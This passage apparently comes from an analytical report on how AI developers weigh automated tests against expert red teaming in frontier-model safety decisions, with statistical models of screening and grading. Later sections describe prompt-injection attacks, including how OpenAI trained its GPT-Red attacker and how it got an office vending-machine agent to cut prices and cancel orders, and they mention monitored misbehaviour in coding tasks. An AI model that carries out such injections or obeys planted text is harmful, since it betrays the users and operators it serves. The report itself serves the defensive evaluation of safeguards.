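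OpenAI exempted Luna from the automated biology tests for the Critical threshold because it had scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on all four tests for High. The High tests cover troubleshooting laboratory work, while the Critical tests cover predicting how proteins and viruses will behave, so the exemption assumes that a model that is weaker at the first is also weaker at the second. The other scores in the card only weakly support this assumption. GPT-6 Sol is less capable than Astra overall, but it scored slightly higher on two of the four Critical tests. The differences are small enough to be noise, and every model scored well below the indicative thresholds, so the exemption probably made no difference for Luna. Exempting a model would be riskier if related models had scored closer to the thresholds.

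### Releases that get the least expert attention

A larger model's assessment often also covers smaller models made from it. If a model is below High, versions that OpenAI makes by distilling it (training another model to imitate it), fine-tuning it or compressing it ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to believe that their abilities have increased significantly. This is reasonable for compression, which seldom makes a model more capable, but less so for fine-tuning, which is often meant to make a model better at something.

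Minor updates are similarly exempt from the *Preparedness Framework* unless they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability, but somebody has to test an update to discover that. OpenAI partly fills this gap with "light-touch evaluations", which it may run when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. It also decides every six months whether to update the published safety reports on its most capable models. It can leave a report unchanged if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

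A "pro" version typically spends more computing on each answer than the standard version. The framework doesn't mention pro versions by name, but OpenAI is supposed to test a model at its most powerful settings, so the original tests should already cover any pro version planned at the time. A pro version added later needs a new assessment only if the change is significant enough that the old report no longer reasonably applies. The extra computing can matter a great deal. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, models solved some tasks only after the institute raised the token limit.

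A developer can also declare that a model is not at the frontier. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, the same month as the new framework, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. The framework covers "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to release but does not define the term, and OpenAI promises to publish test results only for "major deployments". It is therefore hard to argue that the missing card broke the written rule. OpenAI may still have tested the model, but without a card, people outside the company could not check at release which tests it had run or whether it was right to call the model non-frontier.

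The companies give similar reasons for these exemptions: a model that adds little to what is already available adds little risk, the safeguards from earlier releases still apply, and expert time is better spent on the most capable systems. For the same reasons, OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards and little new stress-testing. The argument holds as long as the developer is right about which models add little. Developers usually judge this by an automated test or their own classification.

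A new product built on an existing model can get more attention from human testers than a new model. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched dots, agents that run continuously and can handle a user's email and calendar. They use Astra, a model OpenAI had already assessed, but they read far more untrusted material than a chatbot does. OpenAI tested them with an automated attacker and human red teamers. None of the 16,600 malicious emails in the automated attacker's largest test succeeded. The red teamers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation, and OpenAI changed its rules on confirmation before the launch.

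### The decision that Astra had reached Critical

OpenAI's assessment of Astra's hacking ability is the clearest public case of experts contributing to a threshold decision. On August 7, 2026, nearly a month before the release, the company announced that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations.

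OpenAI acted as soon as it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, without waiting for proof that it had. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, so waiting for a firmer answer would have meant continuing to run a possibly Critical model without them.

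A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important real-world systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. Ordinary benchmarks are a poor test of the first ability because they mostly use known flaws.

ExploitBench tests whether models can build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. In one task, though, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled from its training. OpenAI concluded that such knowledge may have inflated the score, so it built a new version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra's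 best success rate on that version was 31.5%. During the new test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI then had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, supervised by OpenAI's security experts. The experts could watch for danger and check the results, but not suggest ideas or steer the model away from dead ends. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself working as assistants. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser. The experts found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version, so OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

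The model did the searching, so this was not expert red teaming in the usual sense. The experts mainly chose realistic targets, kept the experiment safe and judged whether an apparent success was real. An automatic scorer that checked only whether the attack worked would have missed what they discovered about the browser build and counted the first result as a complete success.

The outside evidence was less clear. Irregular, the private evaluator, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts had seen the model break into a hardened browser and operating system, but it is not obvious that two targets count as "many", as the definition requires. Deciding that Astra met the definition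 therefore took judgement as well as measurement. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed the model had reached Critical. If the designation was wrong, it erred on the side of caution, because it brought stronger safeguards and delayed parts of the model's development and release.

OpenAI used different kinds of evidence for Astra's other thresholds. In biology, Astra exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of the four tests for High, two of which may have saturated. OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution and noted that laboratory trials might eventually change this. It decided that Astra was below Critical in biology because the model fell short on all four automated tests for that threshold. Three of these tests were new, and OpenAI called their indicative thresholds preliminary. Fourteen outside experts influenced the result by answering a survey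 that helped to set those thresholds. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, also examined the model, partly by hand, but OpenAI's published conclusion follows directly from the four automated tests.

In these cases, expert work supported the finding that a model had reached Critical, while the findings that models had not reached it rested mostly on automated scores. OpenAI's written rule makes this pattern likely because low scores can end an assessment. Whether this is sensible depends on how often the automated tests miss a dangerous model.

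### The evidence at Astra's launch

OpenAI can release a model that reaches a threshold if it shows that its safeguards reduce the risk enough. When Astra came out on September 3, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) listed seven points about the launch. One was Astra's Critical rating. The others were that Astra was harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, better behaved, covered by new monitoring, harder to monitor through its written reasoning, safer when browsing or doing office work, and safer in high-risk conversations.

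The claim about jailbreaks had the broadest support. Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyberattack requests that AI attackers had written to defeat earlier models; GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 59%. OpenAI also ran adaptive automated attackers, and one part of this testing used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip. Four private red-teaming organisations then attacked the model using both people and automated methods, with more information about the safeguards than ordinary users have. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

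Evidence about behaviour came mostly from automated tests. OpenAI simulated how Astra would have handled more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, and its monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as for GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute measured how well Astra can control or hide its reasoning, but did not finish testing it as an agent. The only clearly unfavourable item on OpenAI's list was that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway, citing its better overall behaviour and the additional monitoring.

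OpenAI's leadership made the final decision, using the Safety Advisory Group's advice and an internal safeguards report. The system card contains only a summary of that report. The *Preparedness Framework* required a report on the safeguards and how well they worked, but left the use of outside red teams up to OpenAI.

### The decisions compared

In the last column, "optional" means that the developer's policy allowed it to leave the evidence out. In several cases it did.

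| Decision | Evidence that settled it | Evidence that was optional |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a covered model is below High | Automated scores under every indicative threshold | Expert red teaming, laboratory studies, outside evaluators |
| OpenAI: a distilled or compressed model needs no new safety measures | The original model's assessment | New expert work, unless OpenAI suspects a significant increase in ability |
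| OpenAI: GPT-4.1 needs no system card | OpenAI's judgement that it was not a frontier model | Published test results |
| Anthropic: Sonnet 5 gives limited help with novel weapons | Automated scores comparable to those of Opus 4.8 | Expert red teaming and uplift trials, both omitted |
| Anthropic: Sonnet 5 cannot automate AI research | Lower automated scores than Mythos 5 | Internal survey, omitted |
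| OpenAI: GPT-6 Sol and Luna are below Critical in cybersecurity | Automated tests and comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol | Expert-led attacks on real systems |
| OpenAI: Luna needs no Critical tests in biology | Lower scores than GPT-5.6 Sol on the four tests for High | The automated Critical tests, omitted |
| OpenAI: Astra is High in biology | Three of four automated tests over their indicative thresholds, plus caution | New laboratory trials |
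| OpenAI: Astra is below Critical in biology | Four automated tests, with thresholds informed by an expert survey | SecureBio's evaluation, which took place |
| OpenAI: Astra may be Critical in cybersecurity (August) | Internal evaluations and expert assessments | Testing by outside organisations |
| OpenAI: Astra is Critical in cybersecurity (September) | Benchmarks and expert-supervised attacks on a browser and an operating system | Irregular's evaluation, which took place |
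| OpenAI: Astra's safeguards are sufficient for release | Internal safeguards report, drawing on automated and human attacks | Four outside red teams, which took part |

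## When a cheap test can replace an expensive one

OpenAI's rule treats automated tests as a screen, since low scores can end an assessment. Doctors do the same when the definitive test for a disease is invasive or costly. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that they can give everyone a cheap test first and use the result to decide who should have the definitive one. The calculation of whether a negative result is enough to stop testing is much the same for an AI model as for a patient.

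### The chance of danger after a pass

Let *p* be the chance, before any testing, that a model is dangerous. The screen flags a dangerous model with probability *s*, its sensitivity, and wrongly flags a safe one with probability *f*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is dangerous even though it passed is

*q* = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The developer can release the model at this point or have experts test it first. The experts charge *C*, and waiting for them costs the developer *D*. They recognise a dangerous model with probability *t*, and each one they catch averts an expected loss of *L*. Expert testing is therefore worth its cost when

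*q* · *t* · *L* > *C* + *D*.

Suppose that 5% of models are dangerous and that the screen flags 80% of those and 10% of the safe ones. Suppose also that the experts catch 90% of dangerous models, charge $1 million and cause a delay that costs $20 million. The probability that an unflagged model is dangerous is then *q* = 0.01 / 0.865, or about 1.2%, and the experts are worth paying to test it if *L*, the loss from releasing a dangerous model, exceeds about $2.0 billion. If the screen flags only 40% of dangerous models, *q* rises to 3.4% and the threshold falls to about $0.69 billion.

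*L* is smaller than the damage a disaster would do, because many dangerous models would never cause one. If releasing a dangerous model had a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in damage, *L* would be $2 billion, almost exactly the break-even point in the first case.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of danger after a pass | Experts worth paying once *L* exceeds |
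|---|---|---|
| As in the first case | 1.2% | $2.0 billion |
| Screen catches 40% of dangerous models | 3.4% | $0.69 billion |
| No screen at all | 5% | $0.47 billion |
| 1% of models are dangerous | 0.2% | $10.4 billion |
| 20% of models are dangerous | 5.3% | $0.44 billion |
| Experts charge $5 million | 1.2% | $2.4 billion |
| Experts cause no delay | 1.2% | $0.10 billion |
| Experts catch 45% of what the screen missed | 1.2% | $4.0 billion |

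Delay affects the break-even figure far more than the experts' fee does. If the experts could work while the developer was still finishing the model, paying them would be worthwhile at a twentieth of the original figure. Quintupling their fee would raise that original figure by only a fifth.

The last row concerns the assumption that the experts' sensitivity is their sensitivity to dangerous models the screen has missed. Those models may be unusually hard to catch. If a model passed the screen because its dangerous ability appears only with an unusual set of tools, experts without those tools will probably miss it too. But experts who test for quite different things than the screen does could catch these models as often as any other dangerous model.

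The answer depends heavily on *p*, which nobody knows with any confidence. A developer that wants to skip expert testing can justify that by assuming that dangerous models are very rare. The formula also leaves out the loss when experts wrongly hold back a safe model. Including it would raise the break-even point.

### Who bears the loss

A developer deciding in its own interest counts only the part of *L* that it would bear. Most of the damage from a cyberattack or an epidemic would fall on other people, and a company can't pay out more than it has. If the developer in the first case expects to bear a tenth of the loss, it will not pay for experts unless the total loss exceeds about $20 billion. For any loss between $2 billion and $20 billion, expert testing is worthwhile for society but not for the developer. A liability rule that made the developer bear half of the loss would lower its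 break-even point to about $4 billion.

Delay can also cost society less than it costs the developer, because some of the revenue the developer loses goes to its competitors. If only half of the $20 million were a loss to society, the social break-even point would drop to about $1.1 billion, which would widen the gap.

### How much a clean run proves

The example assumed a sensitivity of 80%, but a tester can sometimes calculate the sensitivity of a fixed list of prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) starts with the chance that an unsafe model produces no harmful replies. If the model gives a harmful reply to a share *h* of prompts, and the prompts are independent of one another, that chance is (1 − *h*)ⁿ for *n* prompts.

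The same test suite can be excellent at detecting common failures but close to useless for rare ones. AdvBench, a widely used public suite, has 520 prompts. If a developer flags any model that produces at least one harmful reply, the suite's sensitivity is 99.5% for a model that fails on 1% of such prompts, 41% for one that fails on one in a thousand, and 5% for one that fails on one in ten thousand.

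An acceptable model may also fail occasionally, so a clean run counts for something only if it is less likely from a dangerous model than from an acceptable one. Kaur mostly compares a dangerous failure rate with one half as high. A clean run then multiplies the odds of danger by

[(1 − *h*) / (1 − *h*/2)]ⁿ.

With 520 prompts, this factor is 0.07 if the dangerous rate is 1%, which lowers a 5% chance of danger to about 0.4%. If the dangerous rate is 0.1%, the factor is 0.77 and the chance falls only to 3.9%.

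Kaur also calculates how many prompts a decision would need. Let *R* be the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. Releasing is the better choice when the odds of danger are below 1/*R*. If the odds start even and *R* is 100, a clean run has to reduce them by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts for a dangerous rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. The largest of the eight suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts.

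These figures are optimistic because writers of test suites often produce many variations on one template. If each template yields 25 prompts and results from the same template have a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur also assumes the failure rates because there are few published estimates for leading models.

Comparing two models' failure rates takes more data than showing that one model rarely fails. If a new model fails 0.5% of the time and its predecessor fails 1% of the time, a developer that tests each with 520 prompts has a 22.6% chance of detecting the difference. The developer would need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance. Similar scores on a small safeguard suite are therefore weak evidence that a new model is as safe as its predecessor.

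The same reasoning applies to expert red teaming, where a high attack success rate against dangerous models is not enough to make a clean result informative. In one of Kaur's hypothetical cases, an expert campaign produces a harmful result from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One clean campaign then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. Achieving the same reduction with a fixed suite would take about 4,400 prompts if the dangerous failure rate were 0.1%. But if the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, a clean result would cut the odds by only a third.

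If an expert tries a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the previous reply, the whole sequence counts as one trial. A second trial would require another expert to start over without knowing the first one's results. Developers that count each prompt as a separate trial will greatly overstate their evidence.

A developer can measure a test's sensitivity by running it on models known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur calls this a positive control and reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them. The measured sensitivity could still be too high for a new model that recognises the test and behaves differently.

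### The misses nobody looks for

A developer can't measure a screen's sensitivity from its past results if experts test only the models it flags. Suppose ten of the developer's models are dangerous and the screen flags six of them. The experts confirm that those six are dangerous but never test the other four, so the developer calculates a sensitivity of 100% when the true figure is 60%.

Medical statisticians call this verification bias. It makes the screen look better at catching disease than it is and worse at identifying healthy people, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have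 a biopsy, which finds cancer in five.

Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans represent 400 people, so the five cancers found among them suggest about 50 in the whole group. Scaling up the group with abnormal scans in the same way gives about 67 cancers. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on a small number of missed cases. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, which could easily happen by chance, it would have been 77%. With one cancer it would have been 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in a published study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test. Only 122 of the 435 participants had received the definitive examination, and a single missed case would have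 reduced the figure to 70%.

The remedy is to send experts a random sample of the models that pass the screen. The sample has to be random because the correction assumes that only the screen's result affected which models were checked. If experts instead choose the models that look suspicious, they may find more dangerous ones, but the developer can't extrapolate the result to all the models that passed. The "periodic deeper dives" in OpenAI's framework could serve this purpose if the company chose the models at random and did the dives often enough.

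Auditing often enough is hard when each audit covers a whole model, though. In the first hypothetical case, experts would have to test about 96 models that had passed to expect to catch one dangerous one. Even if they audited 20 and found none dangerous, up to 14% of passes could still be dangerous at 95% confidence, more than the 5% the developer assumed before any testing.

The developer can save most of the cost by auditing after release, when nobody is waiting for the result. At $1 million each, 96 audits would cost $96 million instead of about $2 billion. The public would be exposed to the model in the meantime. The developer could withdraw a model that ran on its own servers, but not one whose weights it had published. Several developers could also pool their audits if their screens were similar.

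The individual replies that determine a model's score are much easier to audit. An automated grader may mark thousands of replies as safe in one evaluation, and experts can read a random sample of a few hundred.

### Correcting many automated grades with a few expert ones

If a developer knows a grader's error rates, it can correct the score for them. For example, if the grader catches 90% of unsafe replies, wrongly flags 5% of safe ones and reports that 9% of replies are unsafe, subtracting 5% from 9% and dividing by 0.90 − 0.05 gives a true rate of about 4.7%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the error rates into the estimate itself. According to the paper, most existing evaluations either treat automated grades as correct or adjust them by rules of thumb.

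Error rates measured on one model may be wrong for the next, so the developer needs some new expert grades for each model. Prediction-powered inference uses these grades to correct the automated score directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have many predictions but few careful measurements.

Applied to a safety test, the method has two steps. The grader first scores *N* replies and the developer takes the average. Experts then score a separate random sample of *n* replies, which the grader scores as well, and the developer subtracts the average difference between the two sets of grades. However biased the grader is, its bias cancels out on average. The 95% confidence interval is the corrected estimate plus or minus

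1.96 · √(σ²_d / *n* + σ²_a / *N*),

where σ²_d is the variance of the difference between automated and expert grades and σ²_a is the variance of the automated grades. Since *N* is usually large, almost all of the uncertainty comes from the first term. A grader that usually agrees with the experts makes σ²_d small, so the developer needs fewer expert grades.

Suppose an automated grader marks 10% of 10,000 replies as unsafe. Experts read another 300 and find 24 unsafe. The grader catches 21 of these, misses three and wrongly flags six safe replies. It therefore flags 27 of the 300, which overstates the unsafe rate by one percentage point, so the corrected estimate for the model is 9%, plus or minus 2.0 points. The 300 expert grades alone would have given 8%, plus or minus 3.1 points. Experts would have had to grade about 680 replies to match the narrower interval without the grader. If the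 grader had wrongly flagged 15 safe replies instead of six, the interval would have been plus or minus 2.8 points, only slightly narrower than the one from the expert grades alone.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues tested the method on real data and found a similar spread in how much it reduced the measurements needed. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human classifications with a computer's predictions and 449 without. For a question about gene expression, the number of measurements fell only from 900 to 764. When they treated the predictions as if they were correct, the confidence interval missed the true value in every case.

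If the grader is poor enough, the original method is less precise than using the expert grades alone, because correcting for the grader's errors adds more noise than its scores remove. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight that reduces the grader's influence when its predictions are poor. With enough data, including the grader then doesn't make the estimate less precise, though it may not improve it much.

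### How many expert grades to buy

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how to divide a fixed budget between a cheap rater and an expensive one. The cheap rater grades every reply, and a random share also goes to the expensive one. Let *c* be the price of a cheap grade divided by the price of an expensive one, *E* the average squared difference between the two grades, and *V* the variance of the expensive grades. The share that gives the most precise estimate for the money is

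√[*c* · *E* / (*V* − *E*)].

In the example with 300 expert grades, *E* is 0.03 and *V* is about 0.074. If an automated grade costs two cents and an expert grade costs $20, the developer should send about 2.6% of replies to experts. For 10,000 replies, that means spending $5,200 on about 260 expert grades and $200 on automated ones. If automated grades cost ten times as much, the share sent to experts only about triples, to 8.3%, because it rises with the square root of the automated grade's price.

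When *E* is nearly as large as *V*, or larger, the rule is to drop the cheap rater and pay only for expert grades. This happens easily when failures are rare, as they often are in safety tests of a well-protected model. If 1% of replies are unsafe, *V* is 0.0099. A cheap rater that is wrong about 1% of replies has an *E* of 0.01, so under this rule it is no help, even though it is 99% accurate.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues also vary the share of replies sent to the expensive rater. Replies with more uncertain cheap ratings are more likely to be sent, and above a certain level of uncertainty all of them are. They tried this on Chatbot Arena, a collection of comparisons between chatbots' answers, to estimate how often people would prefer GPT-4 to Claude 2.1. To reach a typical error of five percentage points, the method needed about 40% of the budget required with expensive ratings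 alone.

But both raters in that experiment were language models. The "expensive" one was a majority vote of ten evaluations by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a small model trained to predict Gemini's choices. Human experts may be harder to predict. On a question-answering dataset with human grades, the method still saved money, but choosing replies by the cheap rater's uncertainty was hardly better than choosing them at random. A developer also has to know *E* and *V* before applying the rule. It can take them from a similar evaluation of an earlier model, or start by having experts grade a batch of replies (200 in these experiments).

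### Graders no better than the model they grade

Automated graders are usually language models, and a frontier model under test may be more capable than its grader. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that this limits how many expert grades automated grading can replace. If the grader agrees with the experts at least half of the time, but no more often than the tested model is correct, no unbiased method of correcting its grades can reduce the number of expert grades needed by more than half, even with unlimited automated grades.

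The proof uses the correlation ρ between the automated and expert grades. With the best possible correction, each expert grade provides as much information as 1/(1 − ρ²) expert grades would on their own. Under the condition above, ρ² can't exceed one half, so this multiplier can't exceed two. For example, if a model replies safely 95% of the time and a grader agrees with the experts on 94% of those replies and the unsafe ones combined, the grader is wrong about 6% of replies, while only 5% are unsafe. The grader's flags must either miss many of the unsafe replies or include many safe ones, so they can't provide much information about how many replies are unsafe.

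Dorner and colleagues measured the ceiling on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers. The ceiling was below two in nearly every case, and often well below two on MMLU, even when the grader was somewhat better than the model it graded. The exceptions were cases where leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The models date from 2023 and 2024, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are used.

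High agreement with experts is therefore a poor reason to trust a grader. A grader that marked every reply from the model above as safe would agree with the experts 95% of the time but provide no information. Uncorrected grades can also rank models incorrectly. When Dorner and colleagues replaced the MMLU answer key with Llama 3 70B's answers, which are right 79% of the time, the ranking of the ten best models changed substantially.

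The limit is higher when checking an answer is easier than producing it. If the grader makes a fraction ε of the mistakes that the tested model makes, the multiplier can be as high as 2/ε, so a grader with a tenth of the mistakes could in principle make each expert grade worth 20. Checking is easier in some safety tests. A program can run an attack on a piece of software and see whether it works, and recognising a refusal is usually easier than withstanding a clever jailbreak. But judging whether an unfamiliar laboratory protocol would succeed may be as hard as writing it. For such questions, Dorner and colleagues' result suggests that automated grading might halve the cost of expert grades but won't make it trivial.

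### Averages and worst cases

All of these corrections make the estimate of a model's average failure rate on a particular population of requests more accurate. The expert grades improve the grading only for those requests. Expert red teamers usually look for the worst failure they can find, and the request that causes it may not be in that population. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red teaming as an existence proof, because one example shows that a failure is possible without showing how common it is.

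Suppose that one prompt in a million defeats a model's safeguards and does so every time. A random sample of 10,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing it, even if every response is graded correctly. The average failure rate of 0.0001% would be accurate but would offer little reassurance, since an attacker who finds the prompt can use it repeatedly and share it with others.

A suite may not contain such a prompt. Kaur points out that testers can't use a clean result on one population of requests to put an upper limit on the failure rate in another unless they have reason to think the two are alike. Kaur compared two public suites of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the suites' prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the messages. Those messages came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how much the suites differ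 from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to measure that difference.

This limits the screen's sensitivity, *s*, in the original formula. If half of all dangerous models fail only under attacks that the suite doesn't contain, *s* can't exceed 50%, however many prompts the developer runs and however well it corrects the grades. With the other numbers from the first case, the value of *L* at which experts become worth paying would be at most about $0.8 billion, down from $2.0 billion at 80% sensitivity.

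## Testing safeguards: fixed attacks, automated attackers and human experts

People trying to get past a model's misuse safeguards change their approach whenever an attempt fails, which a fixed list of prompts can't do. Developers can test safeguards by replaying known attacks, running an adaptive AI attacker or paying skilled people to break in. These methods often give different results, and the reason is easy to misjudge. If experts defeat safeguards that passed a fixed set of tests, they may have succeeded because they are human or because they could keep trying new things. In the second case, an adaptive AI attacker might have done as well.

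### Replaying known attacks

OpenAI replays known prompt injections against its new models. One test covers connectors, which let an assistant read material such as a user's email. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of these attacks, GPT-5.2 resisted 97.1% and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them. Yet GPT-Red, the attack model that OpenAI trained, found working prompt injections against every earlier GPT-5 model, including GPT-5.5. The results may differ partly because GPT-Red also attacked web browsing and coding agents.

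How often replayed attacks succeed depends heavily on which model they were written for. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. The organisers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Only 2.5% of them worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model. Attacks that had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but practically none of the 276 that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

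Such a collection consists mostly of attacks that worked on weaker models, because more attacks succeed against them. This one includes 344 attacks that worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 that worked on Opus 4.5. A strong model can therefore do well on the replay even if people who attacked it directly succeeded, as they did against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that defences which scored well against fixed attacks mostly failed against adaptive ones, whether a person or a program adapted the attack.

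Replaying old attacks is still an easy way to check that an update hasn't brought back a weakness that was already fixed, but it may test only one layer of protection. For instance, the refusal rates that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on cyberattack requests describe only the models themselves. A user of either product would also have to get past separate classifiers and account monitoring.

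### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an automated attacker, in July 2026. It began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned through self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents train at the same time and each side makes the other's task harder.

A round of training starts with an ordinary task for the defending model, such as answering a question from a company's files. The training program picks a place where an outsider could plausibly have planted text, such as an email or a search result, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender send private data to an outside address. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what happened and revises the draft. It then submits a final version, which receives no reward if automatic checks find that it broke the rules, for example by changing something an outsider couldn't reach.

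If the attack is valid, the defender continues its task from the point where the planted text appears. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the task, so it can't earn the reward by refusing to work. The program then updates both models and starts another round.

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as DeepMind's attacker had in 2022. OpenAI therefore added defenders with different strengths, so that the attacker was rewarded for finding each one's weakness. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others. When Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker while the defenders stayed fixed, it became good at beating the defender it had trained against and worse at beating unfamiliar ones.

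GPT-Red had more information than most real attackers. It usually received the user's latest message and the original content it was replacing, and it could query the defender a limited number of times. It often also received the probabilities that the defender assigned to its words.

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office, a system GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised on a simulation. It then got the live agent to do everything OpenAI had set as a goal: cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

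### GPT-Red against the crowd

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI rebuilt the prompt-injection contest with GPT-5.1 as the target. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. In its announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

The machine's measured success rate was more than six times as high, but in January 2026 Chouldechova and colleagues argued that attack success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing. They point out that no doctor would judge a new drug by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate. Before comparing two attackers, a reader needs to know what each was trying to achieve, what counted as success, what information and resources each had, and how the individual tries were combined into a rate. The measurements also have to be valid. In one published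 set of 160 "harmful" requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found several that broke no reasonable rule, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering such a request raises the attack success rate even though the answer isn't dangerous.

In the original contest, people succeeded in 0.5% of their attempts to attack Opus 4.5, but they beat it at least once in 35% of scenarios. They made about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had had the same independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have beaten about 80% of the scenarios. They beat far fewer, so the successes must have been concentrated in the easier ones. A reader therefore can't calculate the rate per scenario from the rate per attempt alone.

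The crowd beat Opus 4.5 in 35% of scenarios, the lowest share for any model in the contest, so it must have beaten GPT-5.1 in at least 35% of the scenarios that model faced. OpenAI's 13% must therefore either count something else or come from a differently configured GPT-5.1 (the contest ran it with step-by-step reasoning switched off). The 13% may be the average success rate of individual human attacks. That would fit Wallace and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.5 roughly matched people when it wrote one attack per scenario without testing it. If so, the headline result compares an attacker that could test and revise its work with the typical result of a single human attack.

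The contestants could also test and revise their attacks, since they saw the agent's response to each attempt and chose when to submit one for judging. But GPT-5.1 was included only in the last part of the contest and received fewer attempts than any other model.

The contestants' skill varied widely. Anyone could enter, and the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. One participant built 63 successful attacks from a single template, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The contestants' average performance is a poor guide to what someone that skilled could do if paid to work for a month. The prize pool was $40,000, or about $86 per participant, which is far less than the cost of the computing used for GPT-Red.

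The contestants may also have faced a stricter definition of success. In most scenarios, their attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether GPT-Red had to meet the second condition. *The Attacker Moves Second* acknowledges a similar mismatch in its own contest. Human competitors had to get the agent to complete both the user's task and the attacker's, while the automated attacks only had to get it to complete the attacker's.

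The comparison covers a narrow part of red teaming. People had already written the scenarios and chosen the goals. Wallace and colleagues caution that people might find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. GPT-Red also had less training on jailbreaks, images and attacks that unfold over several messages. The original contest left out the filters that many companies put around their models, so it measured the resistance of the models themselves, not of finished products.

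GPT-Red is probably much better than a typical contestant at this kind of attack. Its training helped, as well as its extra tries, since it beat GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries. On ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, the two models made similar progress at first, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder tasks while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. However, the ratio of 84 to 13 doesn't measure the difference between machines and skilled people.

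### GPT-5.6 and the attacker that trained it

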